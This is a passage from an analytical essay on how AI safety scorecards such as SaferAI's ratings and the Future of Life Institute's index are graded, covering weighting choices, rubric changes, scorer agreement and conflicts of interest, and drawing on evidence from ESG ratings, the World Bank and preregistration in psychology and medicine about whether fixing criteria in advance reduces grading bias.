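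The two indicators added in summer 2026 show why a grader might want to change a rubric between editions. One covers how a company responds to serious safety incidents, and the other covers military use of its AI. Several companies had reversed their bans on military work since 2024, and the US military had used AI to choose targets in its war with Iran earlier in the year, so an index of current harms that ignored military use would have seemed out of date.

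But the institute's staff already knew which companies had military contracts when they added the indicator, so it is ex post for that conduct, however reasonable it is. It does not seem to have been aimed at one company, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all sought defence work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and still gave it the highest grade for current harms, a B-. The institute could have shown how much the two additions affected grades by asking reviewers to also grade the new documents on the seven older indicators alone.

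### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI's largest change came after its 2024 ratings, when it began counting only safety frameworks. A company's score could therefore fall even if the company changed nothing. Stelling and colleagues don't report what each company would have scored under the old rule, so ratings from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

Some figures also changed within the later series. An earlier write-up of the ratings, reproduced in the paper's appendix, gives Anthropic 35%, G42 25% and Meta 22%. Each score is one percentage point lower in the main text. The score that a company could reach by adopting every competitor's best practices also fell, from 52% to 51%. The reason isn't clear, but the changes are too small to affect the ranking.

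They matter more for anyone tracking a single company. In the earlier write-up, SaferAI promised to "keep our methodology fixed" so that readers could follow improvements from one framework to the next. If Anthropic's next framework scored 35%, that would be one point higher than the score in the main text but the same as the score in the appendix. A short log of corrections would prevent this confusion.

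Stein-Perlman made a more drastic change in May 2025, when he completely rewrote AI Lab Watch. He announced the rewrite, so readers knew the scorecard had changed. But percentages from before and after it measure different things, and a website usually shows only its latest version. A reader who wanted to compare them would need a saved copy of the old criteria.

Criteria can also drift within a single edition, as in the White House study, which refined its tests during scoring. To detect this, a grader would have to rescore the first few companies at the end with the final version of each test, because bridge scoring between editions wouldn't reveal it.

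### When graders rewrite the past

Graders outside AI have been changing their methods for longer, and some have changed old scores as well as new ones. Investors use ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to choose stocks and to study whether responsible companies earn higher returns. In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), the finance researchers Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner compared two copies of the scores sold by Refinitiv, a financial data company, downloaded two years apart. Many of the scores differed between the copies, even though they were for the same companies in the same past years.

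Refinitiv introduced a new method in 2020 and applied it to earlier years, but Berg and his co-authors found that the company kept changing past scores after that. Better environmental and social scores were linked to higher stock returns in the rewritten scores but not in the original ones.

Applying a new method to old years is a form of bridge scoring, and it would have helped if Refinitiv had kept the original scores next to the new ones. Because Refinitiv overwrote them, a customer with only the current data couldn't tell that anything had changed. Berg and his co-authors noticed the change only because they had an old copy of the data.

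The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy it was to do business there. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile for changes in method that had lowered its ranking under President Michelle Bachelet. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, recalculated the rankings with a constant method, and most of Chile's decline disappeared. Their recalculation could not show why the Bank's staff had changed the method. Romer had suggested that politics might have played a part, but he withdrew this, and an external audit found no evidence of it.

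China's ranking in the same report is a clearer case of favouritism. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that a draft of the 2018 edition had put China in 85th place, seven places lower than the year before. Senior leaders at the Bank, which was seeking China's support for a capital increase, pressured the staff who compiled the report. The staff changed some of China's data, and the published report put China in 78th place. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her own role. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021.

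Bridge scoring would not have caught this, because the Bank's staff had changed how they treated one country's data rather than the method for every country, and outsiders never saw the draft that ranked China 85th. The investigators needed internal emails and interviews to find out what had happened.

The changes to AI scorecards look much more like announced improvements. Wan and colleagues publish a count of the indicators they added, changed and kept, with their reasons. Announced changes can still favour someone or mislead people who see only the headline. IBM gained most from the 2025 rewrite, but it also disclosed far more than its competitors and was the only company to satisfy six of the indicators. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalised the scores, another researcher reviewed his work, and Google's score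 had fallen by six points.

SaferAI's one-point revisions are closer to Refinitiv's unexplained changes, but they are much smaller, and both sets of figures are still available. There is no public sign that anyone has changed an AI scorecard to help or hurt a particular company. But a change like the one to China's ranking would be easiest to hide in a grade that depends on confidential scores or unpublished drafts, because outsiders would have nothing to compare the grade with.

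## How far can a grader's choices move a score, and do graders use that room?

A grader can change a ranking without changing the criteria or the companies' documents. With slightly different weights, for example, SaferAI would have ranked OpenAI above Anthropic, and Google DeepMind above Meta. This shows how much freedom graders have, but not whether they use it to favour or punish a company.

### Changing the weights

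SaferAI gives its four parts equal weight. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance, an average of 21.25%. Google DeepMind got 22%, 21%, 27% and 11% on the same four parts, an average of 20.25%.

Meta is ahead on three parts, but Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on treatment. A grader could reasonably think treatment matters most, since security and safeguards are what stop a dangerous model from doing harm. If treatment counts for 40% and the other parts for 20% each, the order reverses:

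Google DeepMind: 0.2 × 22 + 0.2 × 21 + 0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × 11 = 21.6

Meta: 0.2 × 23 + 0.2 × 27 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 21.0

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, where it scores 49% and OpenAI scores 35%. Another grader might give governance less weight, because it is hard to tell from a document whether a committee has real power. If governance counted for 10% and the other three parts for 30% each, OpenAI would lead 32.9% to 31.3%.

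| Company | Equal weights | Treatment 40%, others 20% | Governance 10%, others 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| G42 | 24.25 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Meta | 21.25 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.25 | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Smaller changes in the weights would be enough to change the ranking. If the other three parts share the remaining weight equally, Google DeepMind passes Meta once treatment counts for more than about 34%, and OpenAI passes Anthropic once governance counts for less than about 19%. SaferAI publishes these scores as whole percentages, so rounding could account for Google DeepMind's 0.6-point lead in the table, but not for OpenAI's 1.6-point lead.

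The twelve companies form 66 pairs. In 33 of them, one company scores at least as high as the other on all four parts, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. OpenAI, for instance, scores higher than nine companies on every part, so it can't rank lower than third under any weights.

SaferAI's equal weights are the obvious default, and a grader who wanted to help a particular company would probably have needed less obvious ones. But even with equal weights, scores depend on how the grader divides the subject. If SaferAI had combined identifying and analysing risks into one part and weighted the three resulting parts equally, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would have been 3.5 points instead of 1.

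### Scoring the same framework twice

SaferAI has graded the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework at least twice. It published an earlier set of ratings on 17 July 2025, which covered frameworks from that year and also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) list scores on SaferAI's criteria from the same month.

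| Company | Identifying risks, July 2025 | Identifying risks, 2026 paper | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | 23% | 16% |

OpenAI gained five points on identifying risks and lost three on governance. The five-point gain combines larger changes that partly cancelled out. Its score for classifying known risks apparently rose from 30% to 63%, while its score for risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to a particular harm) fell from 36% to no more than 29%. SaferAI may have reworded some criteria in between, although Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed. If the criteria didn't change, the scorers must have judged the same sentences differently.

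These changes go in both directions and together add only half a point to OpenAI's total, so they don't look like favouritism. But that is half of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI would tie with Anthropic at 34.25% if the main results used the 39% for governance from the 2026 paper's appendix and were otherwise unchanged.

The other companies' changes are harder to interpret. xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025, so its 17-point rise on identifying risks could reflect a better document. Meta updated its framework on 14 July 2025, three days before SaferAI published its ratings, so SaferAI may have scored the older version for those ratings. Meta's ten-point fall on identifying risks lowered its overall score by 2.5 points, more than twice its lead over Google DeepMind.

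The July 2025 sheets also list the weights of individual criteria, so at least some of SaferAI's weights were public a month before xAI published its final framework. If SaferAI kept those weights, xAI's 2026 scores on these two parts are a rare case of a company being graded on criteria and weights that were public before its framework came out.

### How often two scorers agree

In the White House study, the two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their yes-or-no decisions. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement". But two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the figure makes the scorers look more consistent than they were. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

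kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. To work out chance agreement, we need to know how often each scorer awarded a point. Wang and colleagues report only the average after the team had settled its disagreements, 53.3%. If both scorers originally awarded points at that rate, they would both say yes by chance 28.4% of the time (0.533²) and both say no 21.8% of the time (0.467²). Chance agreement is then 50.2%:

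kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Two people who both knew the answers to the same half of the questions and tossed coins for the rest would do about as well. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, 0.51 counts as "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" starts at 0.61. These labels are arbitrary, but they show how much correcting for chance matters.

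The result doesn't depend heavily on how often each scorer is assumed to have awarded points. Kappa would be 0.46 if both had awarded 65% of the points, and 0.53 if one had awarded 43% and the other 63%.

If the team had settled all 117 disagreements in the companies' favour, the average score would have been 24.4 points higher than if it had settled them all against the companies. One different ruling could also have created a tie between two of the leading companies, since OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Companies had an average of seven disputed indicators each.

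Clearer indicators probably leave graders less room. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.7 for the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and at least 0.75 for the third, which had rewritten indicators. But kappa can't detect a bias that both scorers share, so two people who distrust the same company could agree on every decision and both be unfair to it.

### Where the scorecards rank companies differently

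Five rankings include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The table shows how the four companies rank against each other.

| Grading | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK practices, 2023 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| SaferAI, frameworks published before February 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, June 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
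| Future of Life Institute, overall, June 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Meta comes last in every ranking except SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues attribute the exception to their focus on frameworks. Meta makes more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind uses more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

That explains most of the differences, but not the grades the Future of Life Institute gave for frameworks alone. Its reviewers used SaferAI's four headings and drew on SaferAI's evidence, yet gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

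One possible reason is that they read newer documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in April 2026, after SaferAI finished. Of the five frameworks both groups graded, only OpenAI's and xAI's had not changed, and both groups put OpenAI's well ahead of xAI's.

The reviewers may also have weighted the headings differently from SaferAI. They praised Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to established security levels, which falls under treatment, and Meta for its threat modelling, which falls under identifying risks. A reviewer could agree with all of SaferAI's scores and still put Google DeepMind first by giving treatment a little over a third of the weight.

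Reputation may also have affected the grades. Google DeepMind got a higher grade than Meta in all five of the index's other domains, and some reviewers graded both companies on several domains. Their general impression of each company could have affected how they read its framework. The institute could test this by asking reviewers to grade the older versions with the companies' names removed. If Google DeepMind still got the higher grade, neither the new versions nor its reputation could fully explain the gap.

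### SaferAI and G42

Nobody appears to have published direct evidence of motivated grading on an AI scorecard, such as a draft showing that a grader changed a weight after seeing the totals. In several cases, however, a grader had a reason to favor a particular result.

The clearest case is G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI helped to write. SaferAI ranks G42 third, but only because of its governance score of 38%, which is second to Anthropic's. G42 comes fifth or sixth on the other three parts, and would fall to fifth overall if governance had a weight of 10%. SaferAI discloses its help in a one-sentence footnote, without saying who did the work or whether they also took part in the scoring.

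G42's high governance score could simply reflect good advice. Stelling and colleagues think companies can do well on governance by copying other industries, and an adviser on risk management would know what to copy. SaferAI published the paper behind its criteria in the same month G42 published its framework, so its advice to G42 probably drew on the same ideas. In that case G42 earned its score under the rubric, but its future grader had helped it, and most of its competitors probably had no such help.

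SaferAI publishes the passages behind every score, so outsiders could test for favouritism now. They could remove the company names and ask people with no ties to SaferAI to score the passages using the same checklists. If SaferAI favoured G42, G42's scores should fall more than other companies' scores, especially where the wording is vague. If G42 only had good advice, its scores should change about as much as everyone else's.

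### Indicators that reward support for the grader

Two of the ten indicators in the Future of Life Institute's information-sharing domain reward companies for supporting the institute's own work. One is for answering its survey, and the other is for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The institute organised that statement, but the grading sheet given to reviewers doesn't include that fact.

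Z.ai both signed and answered the survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of a graded company to sign, although a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. If the institute's reviewers were rewarding allies, Z.ai should have done unusually well, but it got a D for information sharing, the same as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which had done neither. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B+, though none of its leaders signed.

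The two indicators could still have had a small effect. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, getting an A instead of an F on both would add 0.8 to a company's grade for information sharing and 0.13 to its overall score. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, so these two indicators may have determined which company came fifth.

The institute has reasonable grounds for both, since the survey fills gaps in the public record and a chief executive who endorses a ban publicly commits to restraint. But the institute also benefits when companies answer. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said the number of responses "shows that they care", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute also gave its own statement a separate indicator, while the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which Anthropic's chief executive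 signed, appears only as one piece of evidence under another indicator.

The newer statement is more demanding, which may be why the institute singled it out. The institute's staff could show how much that choice affects the grade by asking reviewers to regrade information sharing without the two indicators. If the staff had considered giving other groups' statements separate indicators, their notes would show why they decided against it.

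### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the 2026 index and told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Anyone can download its models, so it argues that the businesses using them can add the safety controls they need.

Mistral has an obvious interest in blaming the method, but it has a point about at least one indicator. In the domain on current harms, the institute asks whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning a model (training it further), which is very hard to do once people have their own copy. A grader might choose such an indicator out of dislike for open models, or only to find out how easily people can misuse a model.

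The indicator on fine-tuning can't explain most of Mistral's result. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral also still hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which has nothing to do with whether its models are open. To measure any penalty for openness, reviewers could grade an open and a closed model from the same company, or regrade current harms without that indicator.

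### Reviewers with public positions

Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, for example, warned about AI at a United Nations conference around the time the index came out. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous. Other ties could make a reviewer more lenient, such as Robert Trager's work advising industry leaders as well as governments.

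The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It evidently doesn't count public advocacy as a conflict. Doing so would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Experts on catastrophic risk often worry about it, and they may give low grades because companies deserve them.

The panel's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence that reviewers don't just punish companies that disappoint them. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B-. But a critic who suspects the panel of favoring Anthropic could read the grade as leniency.

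General strictness also distorts a ranking less than hostility to one company does. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and one of them marks every company a full letter lower than the others do. Each company's score falls by 0.2, and their order stays the same. If that reviewer is strict only with OpenAI, only OpenAI's score falls, and it may drop a place. Strictness can distort comparisons between domains, though, because reviewers don't grade every domain. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the index, and readers can't tell whether it also had the strictest reviewers.

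Individual reviewers' grades would help to separate these possibilities. The institute could compare each reviewer's grade for a company with that reviewer's average for all nine. If reviewers who had publicly criticised OpenAI graded it below their own averages and the others did not, that would suggest bias, although critics may also know more about the company's failings. The institute already has the grades and could publish the comparison without naming anyone.

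## Does committing to criteria first reduce bias in other fields?

Nobody appears to have tested whether graders of AI safety frameworks become fairer when they fix their criteria in advance. Psychologists have tested the idea on people who judge job applicants and scientific studies, and for more than two decades medical researchers have declared their measures before publishing results. The evidence mostly favours committing early, but the best-known experiment was small, and much of the medical evidence compares periods that also differed in other ways.

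### Changing the job to fit the applicant

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a man, and others about a woman with the same record. The applicant either was streetwise but had little formal education, or was well educated but had little street experience. Participants rated the applicant's strengths and how much each credential mattered for the job.

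Evaluators adjusted their idea of the job, treating credentials as more important when a male candidate had them. They didn't think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. This let them prefer the man and still believe they were choosing on merit, and the people who did it tended to consider themselves more objective.

Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants decide which credentials mattered before learning the applicant's sex. In that group, the preference for the man disappeared. This is the closest experiment to setting grading criteria in advance, and it suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination. But it is one experiment with a small sample. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022), in *Can rubrics combat gender bias in faculty hiring?*, still knew of no other study showing that agreeing on a rubric's criteria beforehand reduces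 bias.

Uhlmann later helped repeat the police chief experiment with a much larger sample. The results, published in 2020, were nearly the reverse of the original ones. Male evaluators preferred the woman. Female evaluators showed some preference for the man, but only in some analyses. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which credentials people called important, and those who thought themselves highly objective favoured criteria that suited the woman.

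Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, and the researchers suspected that some men were trying not to look sexist. The replication casts doubt on how reliably people bend criteria, but it didn't include the step in which participants committed to criteria, so it is not evidence that commitment fails.

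### Judging a method before seeing its result

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, provides stronger evidence for commitment. In its last experiment, parents and people who expected to have children read about studies comparing day care with care at home. One study had assigned children at random, and another had used statistics to match similar children. Participants who hadn't committed to a standard tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their existing beliefs.

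Other participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned the results. Their ratings of the evidence were no longer linked to their prior beliefs, and they changed their beliefs more in response to what they read. Ebersole's study had a large sample and a preregistered prediction, so this result deserves more weight than the hiring experiment.

A later analysis of the same data separated what participants believed from what they wanted. Some thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they presumably hoped to read that day care was just as good. Their judgments followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. An earlier, smaller experiment by Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross had found the opposite. Parents who had already chosen a form of care were about as biased as people who only expected to choose one.

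For scorecards, this means that a grader who expects a weak framework may read it harshly, even without wanting the company to fail. Rules on conflicts of interest address what graders stand to gain but not what they expect, and even a grader with no stake in the result will have expectations.

Ebersole also asked people for their predicted scores on a hard anagram task, either before or after they did it. Those who reported their "predictions" afterwards gave scores closer to their real ones and changed their opinion of their verbal ability less. A grader who remembers always planning to mark down conditional promises could be making the same mistake in good faith, and only a note written before the framework appeared could settle whether they had planned to.

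### A vague scale and a specific rubric

Committing to a criterion is little use if the criterion can mean almost anything. David Quinn, an education researcher, tested a vague scale and a specific one on 1,549 American teachers and described the results in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (2021). Each teacher read a short piece of writing, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, to signal that the author was Black, or Connor, to signal that he was white.

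The teachers first rated the piece on a seven-point scale, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", that didn't explain what each level required. About 35% rated the white child's version at grade level or above, and about 30% did so for the Black child's, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then rated it on a four-point rubric for how well the writer recounted an event. For each version, about 37% gave one of the top two ratings, which required recounting the event with at least some detail.

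The name each teacher saw was chosen at random, so the name caused the 4.7-point gap on the vague scale unless the gap was a fluke. A fluke is plausible because, if about half the teachers saw each version, the margin of error is also about 4.7 points. The margin on the rubric is similar, so a bias of several points there could have gone undetected.

The comparison between the two scales is weaker still, because every teacher used the vague one first. The rubric also had fewer levels and covered only one aspect of writing. Quinn acknowledges that the number of levels may have affected how much bias he detected.

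The teachers also saw the rubric only after they had read the piece and graded it, so the experiment tests how specific the criteria are, not when graders set them. The rubric seems to have helped even teachers who had just given a biased grade, which is encouraging for graders who already have opinions. A detailed rubric written after a framework is published might therefore remove some bias in how graders read the framework, although whoever wrote the rubric could still have chosen criteria to suit a verdict.

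Quinn found no link between teachers' measured racial attitudes and the bias in their grades. If the same is true of people who grade AI companies' safety frameworks, asking them about their opinions of each company would be a poor way to predict who will grade unfairly.

### Should judges choose their own criteria?

*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 ways to make people's judgements fairer, submitted by researchers around the world. More than 20,000 people took part over four rounds. Participants decided which of 64 applicants to admit to an imaginary honour society. Each application showed a photograph, two grade averages, an interview score and the strength of the recommendation letters. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, and participants were supposed to accept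 about half.

Without special instructions, people made the right decision about two-thirds of the time and applied a lower standard to attractive applicants. Some interventions gave participants criteria or a decision rule, while others asked them to set their own. The table shows the six interventions that Roy and colleagues tested in both of the first two rounds. The "leniency gap" is the difference between the standards for less and more attractive applicants, and zero means participants held both to the same standard.

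| Intervention | Who set the criteria | Correct decisions, rounds 1 and 2 | Leniency gap, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 66.5%, 67.8% | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | Researchers | 79.5%, 80.3% | 0.04, 0.02 |
| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | Researchers | 74.6%, 73.7% | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Propositional-Statistical Learning | Researchers | 65.3%, 64.5% | 0.04, 0.00 |
| Criteria from Mean Values | Participants | 65.7%, 67.4% | 0.04, 0.04 |
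| Criteria from Min-Max Values | Participants | 67.3%, 66.7% | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Single-Criterion Exercise | Participants | 66.2%, 65.0% | 0.03, 0.06 |

All three supplied rules shrank the gap in both rounds, and two of them also made people much better at picking the qualified applicants. When participants set their own criteria, the gap usually shrank but their accuracy did not improve, and one exercise lost most of its effect in the second round. The most effective interventions also worked when the irrelevant information was an applicant's political affiliation, and among people who said they had hiring experience.

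The gains in accuracy would be hard to reproduce with safety frameworks. Roy and colleagues constructed the applicants so that the better ones' qualifications added up to a higher total, which meant people could identify them with a good rule, but nobody knows the true total for a safety framework. The third supplied rule almost eliminated favouritism in the second round but made people slightly worse at the task. The Criteria Reinforcement Exercise made people stricter with everyone, cutting the share of applicants they accepted from about 51% to 39%.

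Roy and colleagues tested seven interventions that warned people about bias, and none had an effect that held up in both rounds. Telling participants they would have to justify one of their decisions afterwards also had almost no effect. Publishing reasons for every score, as SaferAI does, puts far more pressure on a scorer than explaining one decision to an experimenter, but the main benefit may still be that other people can check the reasons.

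An older experiment that Roy and colleagues describe seems to contradict Quinn's. In 1994 Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis asked students how much money a piece of journalism was worth. The journalist's sex affected the answers less when students used a vague scale, from "very little money" to "lots of money", than when they named a sum in dollars. But students may have meant a smaller sum by "lots of money" when the journalist was a woman, in which case the vague scale hid the bias instead of reducing it. A letter grade on a scorecard could hide different expectations in the same way, if a reviewer uses a C to mean "adequate" for one company and "better than I expected" for another.

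### When the evaluators know the candidates

Real hiring committees, like graders of safety frameworks, know whom they are judging. Blair-Loy and colleagues studied an engineering department at an American university whose professors agreed to score job candidates on a rubric. It rated research productivity, research impact, teaching, contributions to diversity, potential for collaboration and overall impression, each from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Over four years, professors used it to assess 62 semifinalists, each of whom received between 6 and 21 sets of scores.

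Blair-Loy and colleagues could check one of these criteria, productivity, against outside data by counting each candidate's published articles. Women scored 0.36 points lower than men with the same number of articles and the same seniority. Article counts don't measure quality, so some of the difference might have been legitimate. But the gap was still 0.29 points when they used the H-index, which also reflects how often other researchers cite the work. Half the women received at least one negative written comment, compared with a quarter of the men.

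The professors had agreed in advance to rate productivity, but the rubric apparently left each of them to decide what counted as "good" or "excellent." GovAI's letter grades and the Future of Life Institute's domain grades have the same weakness.

In the four years after the department introduced the rubric, three of its nine hires were women, compared with one of nine in the previous eight years. If the rubric had made no difference, chance alone would produce a shift towards women at least this large about 29% of the time. Blair-Loy and colleagues point out that other things may also have changed.

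Part of any benefit may have come from how the department used the scores. Each meeting began with a colleague presenting everyone's scores and comments without names, so a senior professor couldn't sway the others by speaking first. In a survey that 56% of the professors answered, two-thirds of respondents thought this reduced the first speaker's influence. Women's scores for overall impression were not significantly lower than men's, and a slightly larger share of women than men became finalists.

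*Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu, 2024), a much larger study, examined a reform in Brazil that reduced officials' discretion in public-sector hiring. It found that limiting discretion within existing methods, or adding new impartial ones, cut the gap between men's and women's chances by a third. Abolishing subjective methods such as interviews did not help. Interviews can let in bias, but employers also learn something about applicants from them. The same trade-off probably applies to expert reviewers of frameworks, which is a reason to constrain their judgement instead of replacing it with a checklist.

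### Preregistration in medicine

Researchers face a grader's temptation whenever a study has several measures and they can choose which to emphasise. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial records ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Preregistration removes this choice, because researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they see the data.

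*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, while all the later ones were.

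This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Every trial in the later group was both newer and registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials had not compared treatments with tougher alternatives, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show what caused the fall.

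The paper's best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those results as the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000.

Results on deaths from any cause suggest another explanation, which is that treatments had also become harder to improve on. Researchers have little freedom in how they define death, so registration should hardly affect these results. Yet five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths, and at most one of the later trials did. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

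The timing of registration is also less clear than the headline suggests, because Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it had registered before publication. On their list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those researchers could not have registered there at the outset, although they may well have set the main outcome in an internal plan. Similarly, if a scorecard dates its rubric to the day it publishes the grades, readers cannot tell from that date when the criteria were set.

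Registration doesn't stop researchers from changing their measures later. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared new trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed guidelines on proper reporting, with what the researchers had specified in advance. The team classed 58 of the 67 trials as misreported. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the published articles left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change, about five of each per trial. These counts treat minor outcomes the same as major ones, so they overstate how often a switch changed a trial's main message.

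COMPare could find the switched outcomes because the original plans were available to check the articles against. But the plans alone had not made authors, reviewers and editors keep to them. The team sent the journals a correction letter for every misreported trial, which takes far more work than running a registry.

### Registered reports and detailed plans

Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared these "registered reports" with ordinary papers in psychology. Nearly all the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, but fewer than half of the registered reports did.

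The difference is large, but it has several possible causes. Researchers with a registered report can't as easily pick the analysis that makes their results look best, and the journal can't reject the paper for having a dull result. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, often ones that somebody doubts, so their hypotheses may be less likely to be true. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes, and only the limit on picking an analysis resembles a grader committing to a rubric in advance.

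Abel Brodeur and co-authors came closer to isolating the effect of detail. They examined thousands of results from randomised trials in economics, looking for a suspicious surplus of results that only just reached statistical significance. Registration alone made little difference. The surplus was smaller among studies that also had a detailed analysis plan, which sets out how the researchers will handle the data and which tests they will run. Careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so this comparison, too, can't show that the plans caused the difference. But it is consistent with the hiring department's experience that naming a subject in advance leaves plenty of room for bias.

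### What commitment needs in order to work

The evidence is strongest for specific criteria. The results of the randomised contest favoured clear rules, and the results of Quinn's study of teachers and Brodeur's study of economists also support being specific. A safety framework criterion such as "The company commits to outside testing" is about as specific as many trial registrations. A detailed plan would also specify which wording earns half marks, whether a promise must cover every model, and how to grade passages that conflict.

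The case for a public record is more indirect. Committing seems to have worked in the laboratory experiments even though there was no public record of participants' commitments. But the experimenters knew what participants had chosen, so participants could not quietly revise their choices. People who write a scorecard can quietly revise their criteria, and Ebersole's anagram experiments suggest that they could do so without realising it if they had no dated public copy to check.

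COMPare is the main reason to think that somebody also has to check whether the criteria were followed. The checker needs the original rubric, the score for each indicator and enough of the evidence to see how the grader applied it. SaferAI publishes its scores and reasons in that much detail. The Future of Life Institute's grades are confidential, so a checker could see whether an indicator had been dropped, but not whether a reviewer had ignored it.

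Companies will do some of this checking themselves, because they have good reason to complain when a grader departs from the rubric and lowers their score. They will probably keep quiet about departures that raise it, so an outside checker would need to look hardest at those.

### Would it work for safety frameworks?

Uhlmann and Cohen could hide an applicant's sex until participants had chosen their criteria, but nobody can hide a leading AI company's identity from an expert who has followed it for years. Removing the names from a framework would help a little, but experts would still recognize OpenAI from a passage about "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Graders have often read the company's previous framework, and some have advised the company or seen a draft.

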